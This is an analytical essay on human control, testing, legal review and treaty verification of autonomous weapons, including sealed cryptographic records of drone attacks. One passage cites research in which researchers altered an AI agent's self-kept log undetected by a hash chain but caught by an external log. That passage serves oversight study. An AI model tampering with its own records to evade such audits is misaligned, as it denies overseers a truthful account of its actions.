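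More warnings can also make things worse. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the aircraft's systems produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to recognise that it was stalling. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage with the software's answer and verify it independently. An attack screen could, for example, show the operator the software's label for an image only after the operator has seen the image and made a judgement. This takes time, so it would not help an operator who has only four seconds per request.

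The West Point experiment provides some direct evidence that information about a system's reliability affects trained users. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the source of the advice had been thoroughly tested, but in only 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. A commander could therefore tell trained operators where the software works badly and expect this to have some effect, but the operators would still need information about a particular target to judge it.

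Armies could also measure whether supervisors notice errors. Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray scan to see whether the screener spots it. A training simulator could mix false recommendations with correct ones and record how many of the false ones the operator rejects when recommendations arrive at different rates. If operators miss far more of them when recommendations arrive every four seconds, the army has a reason to give each operator fewer drones.

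### Three standards for human control

Governments and researchers disagree about what people should control. *Meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013, generally means that people must have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force, but there is no agreed test for how much is enough. The officer in the F-18 shooting had the power to stop the attack, but his control would fall short of most versions of this standard because the system gave him false information and he misunderstood what the system would do.

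The American weapons directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgement before the attack, when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. The wording is flexible enough to cover both a ship's missile defence, which has seconds to react, and a planned strike, which may allow hours, but this flexibility also makes the standard hard to apply. It doesn't specify whether four seconds per target is enough, and an armed force that wants to use more machines has an incentive to decide that it is.

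Hawley describes a similarly vague standard. For about 20 years, American air defences had to remain under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience the requirement had little effect, because officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues proposed *meaningful human command*. They argue that meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage their every action. Their alternative builds on mission command, a method from the Prussian army that many Western forces use today. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve, the acceptable risk and the limits on what subordinates may do. The subordinates then decide how to carry it out.

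This fits the way a pilot gives a task to an uncrewed jet better than a standard of constant control does. But mission command relies on subordinates to use their judgement when an order does not fit the situation. A captain ordered to stop vehicles from crossing a bridge should understand that the order does not cover an ambulance. Software will hold fire only if it can recognise the ambulance and someone has instructed it not to attack one. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. Unlike a human subordinate, a machine also cannot be held responsible for a bad decision.

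Commanders could safely give such orders to machines only by translating their intent into limits that software can follow. The choice between approving every attack and setting rules beforehand depends mainly on how much those limits can achieve. The current UN wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows either approach.

### Approving each attack or setting limits beforehand

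The best argument for having a person approve each attack is that the situation can change after launch. A soldier may surrender, or a family may stop its car beside a tank, and a person who looks at the target just before the attack may notice. Separate approvals also limit the damage from a software fault. If an update makes 30 drones mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, an attentive operator may notice the error at the first tractor and stop the other attacks. Without separate approvals, all 30 drones could attack tractors before anyone reacts.

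ARI adds that autonomy is most useful when decisions are fast and communications fail, but AI errors are also hardest to catch in these conditions. If an army removes human approval because there is no time for it, there is also no time for a person to correct a mistake. This is a strong reason not to let a weapon attack without approval just because its radio link is broken.

Supporters of prior limits can reply that late approval may give little real control, as the Tornado shooting showed. Before a mission, commanders may have hours to study the area, consult lawyers and rule out places where civilians live. They can restrict a weapon to certain types of target, a small area and a short period. These limits still work when the link fails, provided the weapon can still measure its position and how long it has been active.

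Some defences cannot work if a person has to approve every shot. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he supports a high level of automation against many ballistic missiles at once because human operators would otherwise be overwhelmed. After Patriot shot down the F-18, its units could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there was often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived.

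The value of prior limits depends heavily on time and place. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a weapon's permitted area at random, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one enters while the weapon is active is:

chance = 1 − e^(−minutes active / 10)

This gives 39 percent for a weapon that is active for five minutes and 99.8 percent for one that is active for an hour. The weapon does not necessarily attack the vehicle, but it then has to distinguish it from a target. Choosing an area with a tenth of the traffic would reduce the five-minute figure to about 5 percent. Limits on area and time therefore work best together.

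Limits also can't correct a bad decision by the people who set them. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, a narrow limit on the area did not protect civilians, because the operators had apparently chosen a petrol station in a city.

Limits set in advance are therefore a reasonable way to control weapons that defend a ship against missiles far from civilian traffic. In a town, or when a weapon attacks people, they are a poor substitute for an operator's approval of each target, because a person's legal status can depend on what they did a moment ago. Even with approval, the number of weapons has to be limited so that the operator has time to examine each target. If each decision takes 10 seconds and all requests may arrive within two minutes, the operator has just enough time for 12 drones but not for 30, even if 30 would be easy to steer.

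### When two fast systems meet

All these forms of control are harder to exercise when the enemy also uses automated weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias could contribute to unintended escalation. Two opposing systems could also escalate a fight without anyone accepting bad advice, because each follows its own rules faster than people can intervene.

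Suppose that countries A and B both patrol a strait with armed drones. Country A's drones answer each shot with one of their own, and country B's answer each shot with two. A fault causes one of A's drones to fire. B's drones fire two shots, A's answer with two, B's fire four, and so on. After k full exchanges, the number of shots in A's next reply is:

shots = (A's replies per shot × B's replies per shot)^k = (1 × 2)^k

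If each side takes two seconds to respond, ten exchanges take 40 seconds and produce a reply of 1,024 shots, assuming the drones have enough ammunition. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had longer than that to judge a single target. Country A's rule looks restrained on its own, since its drones only reply in kind. The exchange grows because the product of the two numbers is more than one, just as a step size that was too large made the swarm's heights swing further apart. If the product were less than one, the shooting would die out.

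Neither country can test this in advance, because neither knows the other's rules. A false alarm could start the exchange, like the false ballistic missile track that radar interference created for Patriot in 2003. Jamming could add to the confusion by cutting one side's supervisors off from their drones while the drones continue to defend themselves.

Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange in Chicago helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered. Opposing armies have no shared exchange that can pause both sides, so each would have to stop its own weapons while the other might still be firing.

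Such an incident might not lead to a war, because if only drones are destroyed, nobody has to avenge a dead crew, and leaders can still decide against a larger response. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off shortly before they were due. He had hours to reconsider. If software had launched the strikes within seconds, he could not have called them off. The danger is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of two autonomous systems escalating in this way, so its likelihood is unknown.

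Designers can reduce it by limiting how many shots drones may fire before a person approves more. In the example, a limit of ten shots on each side would end the exchange after at most 20 shots. But drones that stop firing may be destroyed, so each country would prefer the other to have the lower limit.

It is safer to distinguish between stopping an incoming weapon and attacking whatever launched it. ARI's proposed five-second rule exempts urgent defence, which makes sense for a gun that only shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Such a gun fires nothing back at the enemy, so it cannot add to the exchange of fire. A system that also attacks the launcher can add to it, even if its owner calls both functions defensive.

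## Testing weapons that contain machine learning

Limits on what a weapon may attack, and where and when, protect people only if the weapon stays within them. Armed forces check this through system testing. To show that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong thing, they need thousands of trials, and the results apply only to similar conditions. After each software update, the old results may no longer hold. Meanwhile, the United States has cut most of the staff of its independent weapons testing office and told officials to approve some weapons faster.

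### From a requirement to the battlefield

Engineers often call system testing "verification and validation". Verification checks whether a weapon meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether a weapon that meets them is useful and safe in war.

Consider an imaginary drone that searches an area and attacks armoured vehicles without a person's approval. "It must recognise tanks reliably" is a poor requirement, because no test could settle whether the drone meets it. A better one is that, by day and from up to 500 metres, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its attacks hit anything other than an armoured vehicle. Engineers can then test the drone in stages, which become more realistic and more expensive:

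1. They run the recognition software on labelled images that they kept out of its training.
2. They fly the complete program in a simulator.
3. They connect the real camera and processor to the simulator, which can reveal faults such as overheating.
4. They fly real drones on a range, first without explosives and then with them.
5. Ordinary soldiers use the drone in an exercise, against jamming and other soldiers who play the enemy.
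6. Once the drone is in service, the army records its attacks and failures.

Steckler writes that American law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions to show whether typical military users could fight with a weapon. He cites a RAND report in which testing accounted for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. He also attributes the Switchblade drone's poor performance in Ukraine to limited initial testing, which had not prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there.

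Armies can also neglect the last stage, monitoring a system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange monitoring.

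### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose that each attack by the drone has a chance p of hitting the wrong thing. If the trials are independent, the chance of n attacks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 1,000 trials without a failure 37 percent of the time, so a perfect score in 1,000 trials is weak evidence that it meets the requirement. Testers often want this chance to be no more than 5 percent, which they call 95 percent confidence:

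0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

For any small failure rate, the number of trials is roughly 3/p:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the drone fails once, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. Even a drone that errs on average once in 2,000 attacks, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

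Only attacks count as trials, because the requirement concerns the share of attacks that go wrong. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, so the drones for 3,000 live attacks would cost about $300 million. Testers could instead have a reusable drone dive at an object and pull away, which tests its choice of target but not the impact.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team flies 100 trials a day for 30 days. Trials on the same day share the same weather, light and parked vehicles, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians can correct for this approximately:

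effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent trials. Even if no trial failed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1.1 percent.

### Conditions outside the tests

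A perfect result on a summer range provides no evidence about how the drone will perform over snow. Suppose the drone never attacks the wrong thing in conditions like those on the range, but does so in one attack in five over snow. If one attack in 20 takes place over snow, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent, ten times the limit.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten vehicle types, four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six backgrounds, five kinds of camouflage, four distances and three levels of jamming give 72,000 combinations. At 50 flights a day, testing each one once would take almost four years. Testers could cover every pair of conditions in fewer than 100 well-chosen flights. These would probably reveal a fault that appears whenever a white vehicle stands in snow, but could miss one that also requires low sun.

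Older weapons also meet untested conditions, but engineers can read their written rules to see where they might fail. If a program treats anything above a certain speed as a missile, testers can try objects just below and just above that speed. After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, investigators could read the system's criteria for recognising missiles and see that they were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria for engineers to read. Researchers are developing methods to trace how networks produce their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude that these methods do not yet provide evidence that experts would universally accept.

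Testers estimate a weapon's average error rate across conditions they chose, while an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails most often. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance system. According to Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), engineers spent six days training the system on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

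In a swarm, each drone's behaviour also depends on the others. If one drone can be in 20 relevant situations, three drones can be in 20³ = 8,000 combinations and eight drones in 25.6 billion. If the drones are identical and it doesn't matter which one is in which situation, the numbers fall to 1,540 and about 2.2 million. Radio failures add more cases, because eight drones have 56 one-way links and each may work or fail, which gives 2⁵⁶ patterns, or about 72 million billion. Most of these patterns probably make no difference, but testers don't know in advance which ones do. Thousands of flawless flights by single drones therefore don't show that eight will work safely together.

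Simulation can cover many more cases than a test range. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in its plans for buying weapons and test repeatedly during development, partly with digital twins, which are simulated copies that engineers update with data from the real weapon. But simulated flights over snow are of little use if the simulator models snow badly. For a weapon, the rare failures matter most, and the Delft racing team's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well.

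### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but its own rules also require legal reviews.

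Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. Accurate aim depends mostly on the soldier with a rifle but on the software with the imaginary drone, so the lawyers need to know how often the drone attacks the wrong thing, and under what conditions.

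No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. Because the rate also depends on the surroundings, a useful approval would specify where the drone may operate and what it may attack. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced 43 scenarios set on land, at sea and in the air for states to discuss. UNIDIR supplies legal questions for each but deliberately gives no answers. Reviewers could use the scenarios to find circumstances that the engineers never tested.

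Article 36 covers every step from study to adoption, so it makes sense to review the drone early and again when the test results arrive. Most of the evidence does not exist when the first design is reviewed, but waiting until the army has bought 10,000 drones would leave it too late to change much.

### When an update needs a new approval

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons also covers weapons that a state modifies after reviewing them. This guidance is easy to apply to a new warhead but harder to apply to a retrained network, which may behave differently even though its purpose is the same.

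Suppose the old version of a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new version labels 970 correctly. The new version may have corrected 35 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. If ten of the new errors are cases where it labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the update has made the drone more dangerous to civilians even though its average score improved. Testers therefore need to repeat the cases that the old version got right, a practice called regression testing.

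A sensible rule would depend on what the update changes:

| Update | Repeat the tests? | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the battery display | Only for the affected part | No |
| Retrains the network on winter footage | Yes, including summer cases | Yes, if the kinds of error change or the drone will operate in new conditions |
| Adds trucks to the permitted targets | Yes | Yes |
| Allows use in towns | Yes, in towns | Yes |
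| Removes a person's approval | Yes | Yes |

The US Department of Defense's weapons directive, last revised in 2023, requires tests to check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, so it does not specify how many trials are enough after retraining. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

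Software updates can cause problems even in mature weapons. Steckler reports that THAAD, an American missile defence system that entered service in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

If the software is updated monthly, running 3,000 new trials on each version would require 36,000 trials a year. Testers are more likely to combine stored images, simulation and a few hundred flights. If 299 independent flights produce no failures, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher with 95% confidence. A test of this size would catch a badly broken update but could miss a rise in the error rate from 1 in 1,000 attacks to 1 in 300.

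### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon has an independent office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number rose to 45 by September. Over the same fiscal year, the office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173. The average number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from 2.1 to 3.8.

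By February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. GAO (2026) found that staff feared the armed services could use this route to avoid some realistic tests. The remaining staff also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, a serious weakness in an office that has to judge drones. Drawing on GAO's findings, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) adds in a letter that the office lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

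GAO's evidence is about a higher risk of missed faults, and GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completing their tests or being cancelled.

Outsiders can now check less for themselves because the office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. This concern has some merit for learned software, since a report that a network confuses two vehicles could help an enemy design a decoy. But Congress and the public also used the reports to learn about weapons that did not work, and the law requires the office to publish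 them online, as Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) points out.

Hegseth argues for speed by saying that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that the military should accept more doubt about what it buys so that troops are not left without it. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, supports part of this argument. According to Steckler, it first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it in 2012, but was not ready for operations until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, so the long wait had not made it reliable. The history of the THAAD missile defense system supports the opposite view, because its manufacturer blamed years of failed early tests on rushed development and poor quality control.

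Ukraine has cut testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it". That approach is reasonable for a cheap drone that a person steers, since a failure usually wastes only the drone. But a fault in a weapon that selects its own targets may go unnoticed until the weapon kills civilians or friendly soldiers.

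A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies the argument for speed to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must use relevant test results from other parts of the government and issue temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement that lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that a corrected version from November instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

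Sharing test results saves work if the new users face similar conditions. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is harder to apply to learned software because, after retraining, officials may need new tests to find out whether there is a new risk.

### What technical safeguards can achieve

Limits on operating conditions keep a weapon's use close to the conditions in which it was tested. If commanders may use the imaginary drone only in daylight, in clear weather and on open roads, the 72,000 combinations fall to 600. But fog or a column of refugees can arrive after launch. The drone then has to detect the change and break off, or a person has to recall it, and both responses need testing too.

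Engineers can also add separate safety software that blocks attacks ordered by the learned software if they break written rules, such as a permitted area, a time limit or a maximum number of attacks. This could be a short program, which engineers can test much more thoroughly and can sometimes prove mathematically to follow its rules. It can block only what it can measure, so it would stop an attack outside the permitted area but not one on a tractor inside it. It also depends on an estimate of the drone's position. If that estimate may be off by 400 metres in any direction, a permitted square one kilometre wide has to shrink to 200 metres wide to guarantee that the drone stays inside the original square.

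With staged release, an army could first fly the drone unarmed and record what it would have attacked, then give it to a few units that approve each target, and only later use it more widely. This exposes the software to real weather and enemy deception before it can kill anyone by itself. The early stages produce little data, though. A hundred independent attacks without an error rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, and the first units may have better crews or easier conditions than later ones.

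In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make the weapon fail, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in it. It is probably the best way to find faults that an enemy would exploit, but it doesn't measure how often the weapon would fail in use, because the team deliberately looks for the hardest cases. If the team finds no faults, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or imagination.

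Combat tests weapons in conditions that no range can reproduce. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a plan from October 2026 in which "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which autonomous systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. But combat records have the same gaps as the video that developers use for training. A crew that sees a burning vehicle may log a success and never learn that the vehicle was a tractor. If the Pentagon counted only hits, it could reward software that attacks too readily.

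Field records also have to identify the software version. If 5,000 attacks were spread evenly over ten versions, each would have only 500, and in practice the newest may have none. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon teams that use AI to write software must now record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A similar record of the network on board each weapon would let investigators trace a wrongful attack to one version and ground every other drone that carries it.

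## Checking compliance with limits on autonomous weapons

Treaty verification means that others check whether a state is keeping an agreement. Outsiders cannot reliably tell before an attack whether a drone can choose its own target. Sealed records could show afterwards that a person ordered the attack, if the state kept them and the drone was in contact with its operator. Many of the cheap drones in Ukraine would not meet these conditions.

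### Why inspection before use fails

Inspectors can check a limit on tanks by counting them, since a tank does not become a different kind of weapon after they leave. They did this on visits to bases under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that states also exchanged photographs of each type of tank, along with its weight and the calibre of its main gun.

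Missiles can be harder to tell apart. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which leaves inspectors nothing physical to measure. In their treaty proposal, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that conversion could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Inspectors could ask to read the program, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse. Even if inspectors read it and found no violation, the armed forces could load a different version the next day.

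A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns or attachment points for weapons on vehicles with no room for a crew. But about 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up soon. Such a ban would also be hard to check for the smallest drones, since an FPV drone may differ from a civilian racing drone only in the explosive attached to it.

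The NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI, called arms control of these weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report. It opposed a global ban, but it thought binding limits would probably need effective verification and urged the government to develop the technology for it. Altmann warns that governments have sometimes rejected arms control on the pretext that it could not be verified. The commission is right about inspections before use, but checks after an attack are more promising, at least for large drones.

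### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a rule that covers what people do instead of what a weapon could do. A person must select each target and order each attack, and the state must keep a record that proves this. An international organisation holds only a short code for checking whether anyone has changed the record.

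This code comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A simple sum of the numbers in the file would not be secure, because a cheat could raise one number and lower another by the same amount. A common type of hash function produces a 256-bit code, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different codes.

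For example, an operator at a control station might use a large armed drone to attack a truck:

1. At 14:05:10 on 3 March, the operator marks the truck on the screen, and at 14:05:12 orders the attack.
2. The station saves the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, computes the hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order.
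3. At 14:05:13 the drone launches a missile. A glass box on the drone stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. The station immediately sends its code to the drone, where the glass box stores it too.
5. In April, inspectors visit the base and copy the codes from both boxes. The video stays with the state.
6. The following January, the organisation asks for the original record, computes its hash and compares the result with the code from April.

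If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the inspectors collected the code. The operator's order came one second before the drone launched its missile, so the order could have caused the launch. If the drone had launched at 14:05:11, it would have acted before the order. This comparison works only if the two clocks agree to within a fraction of a second. The station's code in the drone's box also shows that the drone and the station were in contact at the time of the attack. Inspectors can then watch the video to see what the operator knew.

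The long delay protects military secrets. Altmann thinks live monitoring would be too intrusive, and suggests that the organisation wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, before requesting a record. Gubrud and Altmann add that a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". The codes would be unreadable, but their time stamps would show how many attacks a state had made and when. Collecting the codes less often would make this information less useful.

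The proposal has an exception for defences that must react faster than a person can, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a crewed ship. Such defences would still need human supervision and would never be allowed to attack people. Gubrud and Altmann don't expect narrow exceptions to make verification much harder. A record of the incoming missile's path could show inspectors why the gun fired by itself.

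According to Altmann, armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and the necessary software is widely used. But the complete system still needs development and testing, and in 2024, eleven years after the first proposal, he wrote that cheating and ways to prevent it still needed systematic study.

### How many records to check

Inspectors would not have to watch every video. If a share q of the recorded attacks break the rule and inspectors pick n records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

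chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 percent of recorded attacks break the rule, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation. Testers use the same arithmetic to work out how many trials they need to rule out a given failure rate. The total number of records hardly matters once it is large, so 300 checks work about as well for a million attacks as for 20,000. With only 1,000 attacks, about 260 checks give the same chance.

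Rarer violations are much harder to find. If only 1 attack in 1,000 breaks the rule, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and at 1 in 10,000 the chance is 3 percent. Random checks can therefore deter a state from breaking the rule regularly, but they will often miss isolated violations. To catch these, Altmann suggests that inspectors also request particular records when they have grounds for suspicion, for example because a drone reacted unusually fast.

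The inspectors must choose the records after the codes are stored, or the state could prepare convincing fakes of the ones they will want to see. They must also be able to recognise a violation. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, the 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding one, and they need about 600 checks to raise that chance back to 95 percent.

### Attacks that leave no record

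Sampling can find violations only among the attacks that a state recorded. If a state's drones make 10,000 attacks and its records omit the 100 in which the drones chose their own targets, inspectors will find no violations even if they check all 9,900 records.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for AI programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails. If the people responsible for a program could leave an action out of its log without changing any independent record, no check of those records can establish that every action followed the rules. They cite an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented events 28 times in a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A chain of hashes over the log revealed none of the changes, but a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

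In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the glass box on the drone provides a second record. States would register their remotely operated weapons, and inspectors would check that the boxes were working. This would make it hard to hide an attack by a registered drone that returns to base, but the scheme does not cover unregistered drones.

Inspectors could also start from the attacks. Satellite images, witnesses and online videos document many strikes, so inspectors could pick 300 at random and ask the state for the matching codes. Establishing which weapon was responsible would be difficult, because a mine, an artillery shell or a drone from either side could have destroyed a burnt-out truck, and only some of these attacks would need a code.

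Zhao and colleagues allow for evidence to support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One proven violation contradicts a state's claim that people controlled all its attacks, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every attack. In a war many cases would be undecidable, so a treaty would have to specify what happens when a record is missing. If missing records had no consequences, states would have a reason to get rid of them. But if every missing record counted as a violation, an army could break the treaty because a shell had destroyed the records at its control station.

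### Millions of drones and groups outside any treaty

Altmann calls the cost of his scheme negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a drone that costs millions of dollars but less so for one that costs a few hundred. If a tamper-resistant box cost $50, fitting one to each of the 7 million FPV drones that Ukraine expected to build in 2026 would cost $350 million. Storing the codes would be easy, since 7 million codes of 256 bits take up 224 megabytes.

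Inspecting the boxes is harder, because an attack drone normally flies once and blows up. Crews keep their control stations much longer, so inspectors could put the boxes there instead. But a drone that finds its own target may not need a control station after launch, and boxes in control stations would then miss the attacks that drones made by themselves.

Non-state armed groups would not sign the treaty or keep records for inspectors. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-accredited research centre, notes that Islamic State was already building its own drones. According to NSCAI, makeshift autonomous weapons made mostly from commercial parts will be particularly hard to control through regulation, so governments will need to share intelligence and rely on the police. A treaty could still help by requiring states to criminalise building or using such weapons on their territory, as Gubrud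 and Altmann propose.

### Approval without judgement

A matching code shows that a record is unchanged, but not whether the person who approved the attack thought about it. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that even a perfect log of approvals for an AI agent's actions does not show what the approver understood. They add that asking for approval of every action may encourage automation bias.

A sealed record of the Patriot shootdown of an American F-18 in 2003 would have contained an authorised officer's order followed by a launch, with matching codes and times in the right sequence, but it would not have shown that the officer misunderstood what his order would do.

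Gubrud and Altmann respond by setting a strict standard for the decision as well. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must otherwise hold fire. An operator who approves an attack on a blurred shape because the software labelled it a tank would break this rule. Inspectors could often recognise such a case because the record includes the video the operator saw. This rule would also prohibit much of the current use of software that suggests targets, so armies that depend on that software would probably reject the standard.

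A more modest rule could rely on what records measure well, such as how long the operator looked at a target before approving an attack, whether the image was clear enough to identify it, and how often the operator rejected a suggestion. Each record should include everything the operator was handling at the time, because inspectors who saw only the last few seconds of one attack would not know that 29 other requests were waiting. One four-second approval among 30 requests would not prove that the operator failed to think, but a thousand such approvals would be good evidence that the army had left its operators too little time.

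### When the link fails before impact

Terminal guidance causes a special problem because it is designed to work after the drone has lost contact with its pilot. In the original scheme, the station sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack order, and the code's arrival proves that the station and weapon were in contact, but a drone flying into jamming may never receive the code.

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its record. Altmann suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute both codes. This works if the link lasts until then. If the link fails when a drone flying at 100 km/h is 500 metres from its target, the station's last image will have been taken 18 seconds before impact.

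During those 18 seconds, the drone might hit the truck that the pilot marked, drift onto a civilian car, or switch to a more valuable target because its program allows it. The control station would hold the same record in all three cases, so inspectors could confirm that a person chose a target but not that the drone attacked that target.

A treaty could deal with part of this by treating the pilot's lock onto the target as the attack order. The station would seal the image of the marked target and the pilot's command, both of which exist before the link fails. The treaty could also limit the time between lock and impact, for example to 20 seconds, to give the drone less opportunity to find another target. To check what the drone hit, inspectors would need other evidence, such as video from an observation drone. Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem because their link lasts until impact.

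Jamming would also produce many incomplete records of lawful attacks. Suppose 2,000 attacks have incomplete records because of jamming, and another 100 because a drone chose its own target. An inspector who investigated all 2,100 would find one violation for every 20 lawful attacks. An army that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could blame the enemy's jammers, and inspectors would often be unable to disprove this.

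### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes checks that depend much less on the accused state's cooperation. Investigators would examine drones recovered from the battlefield, measure how fast drones reacted and study how groups of them behaved. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a journal article he wrote with Marcel Plichta.

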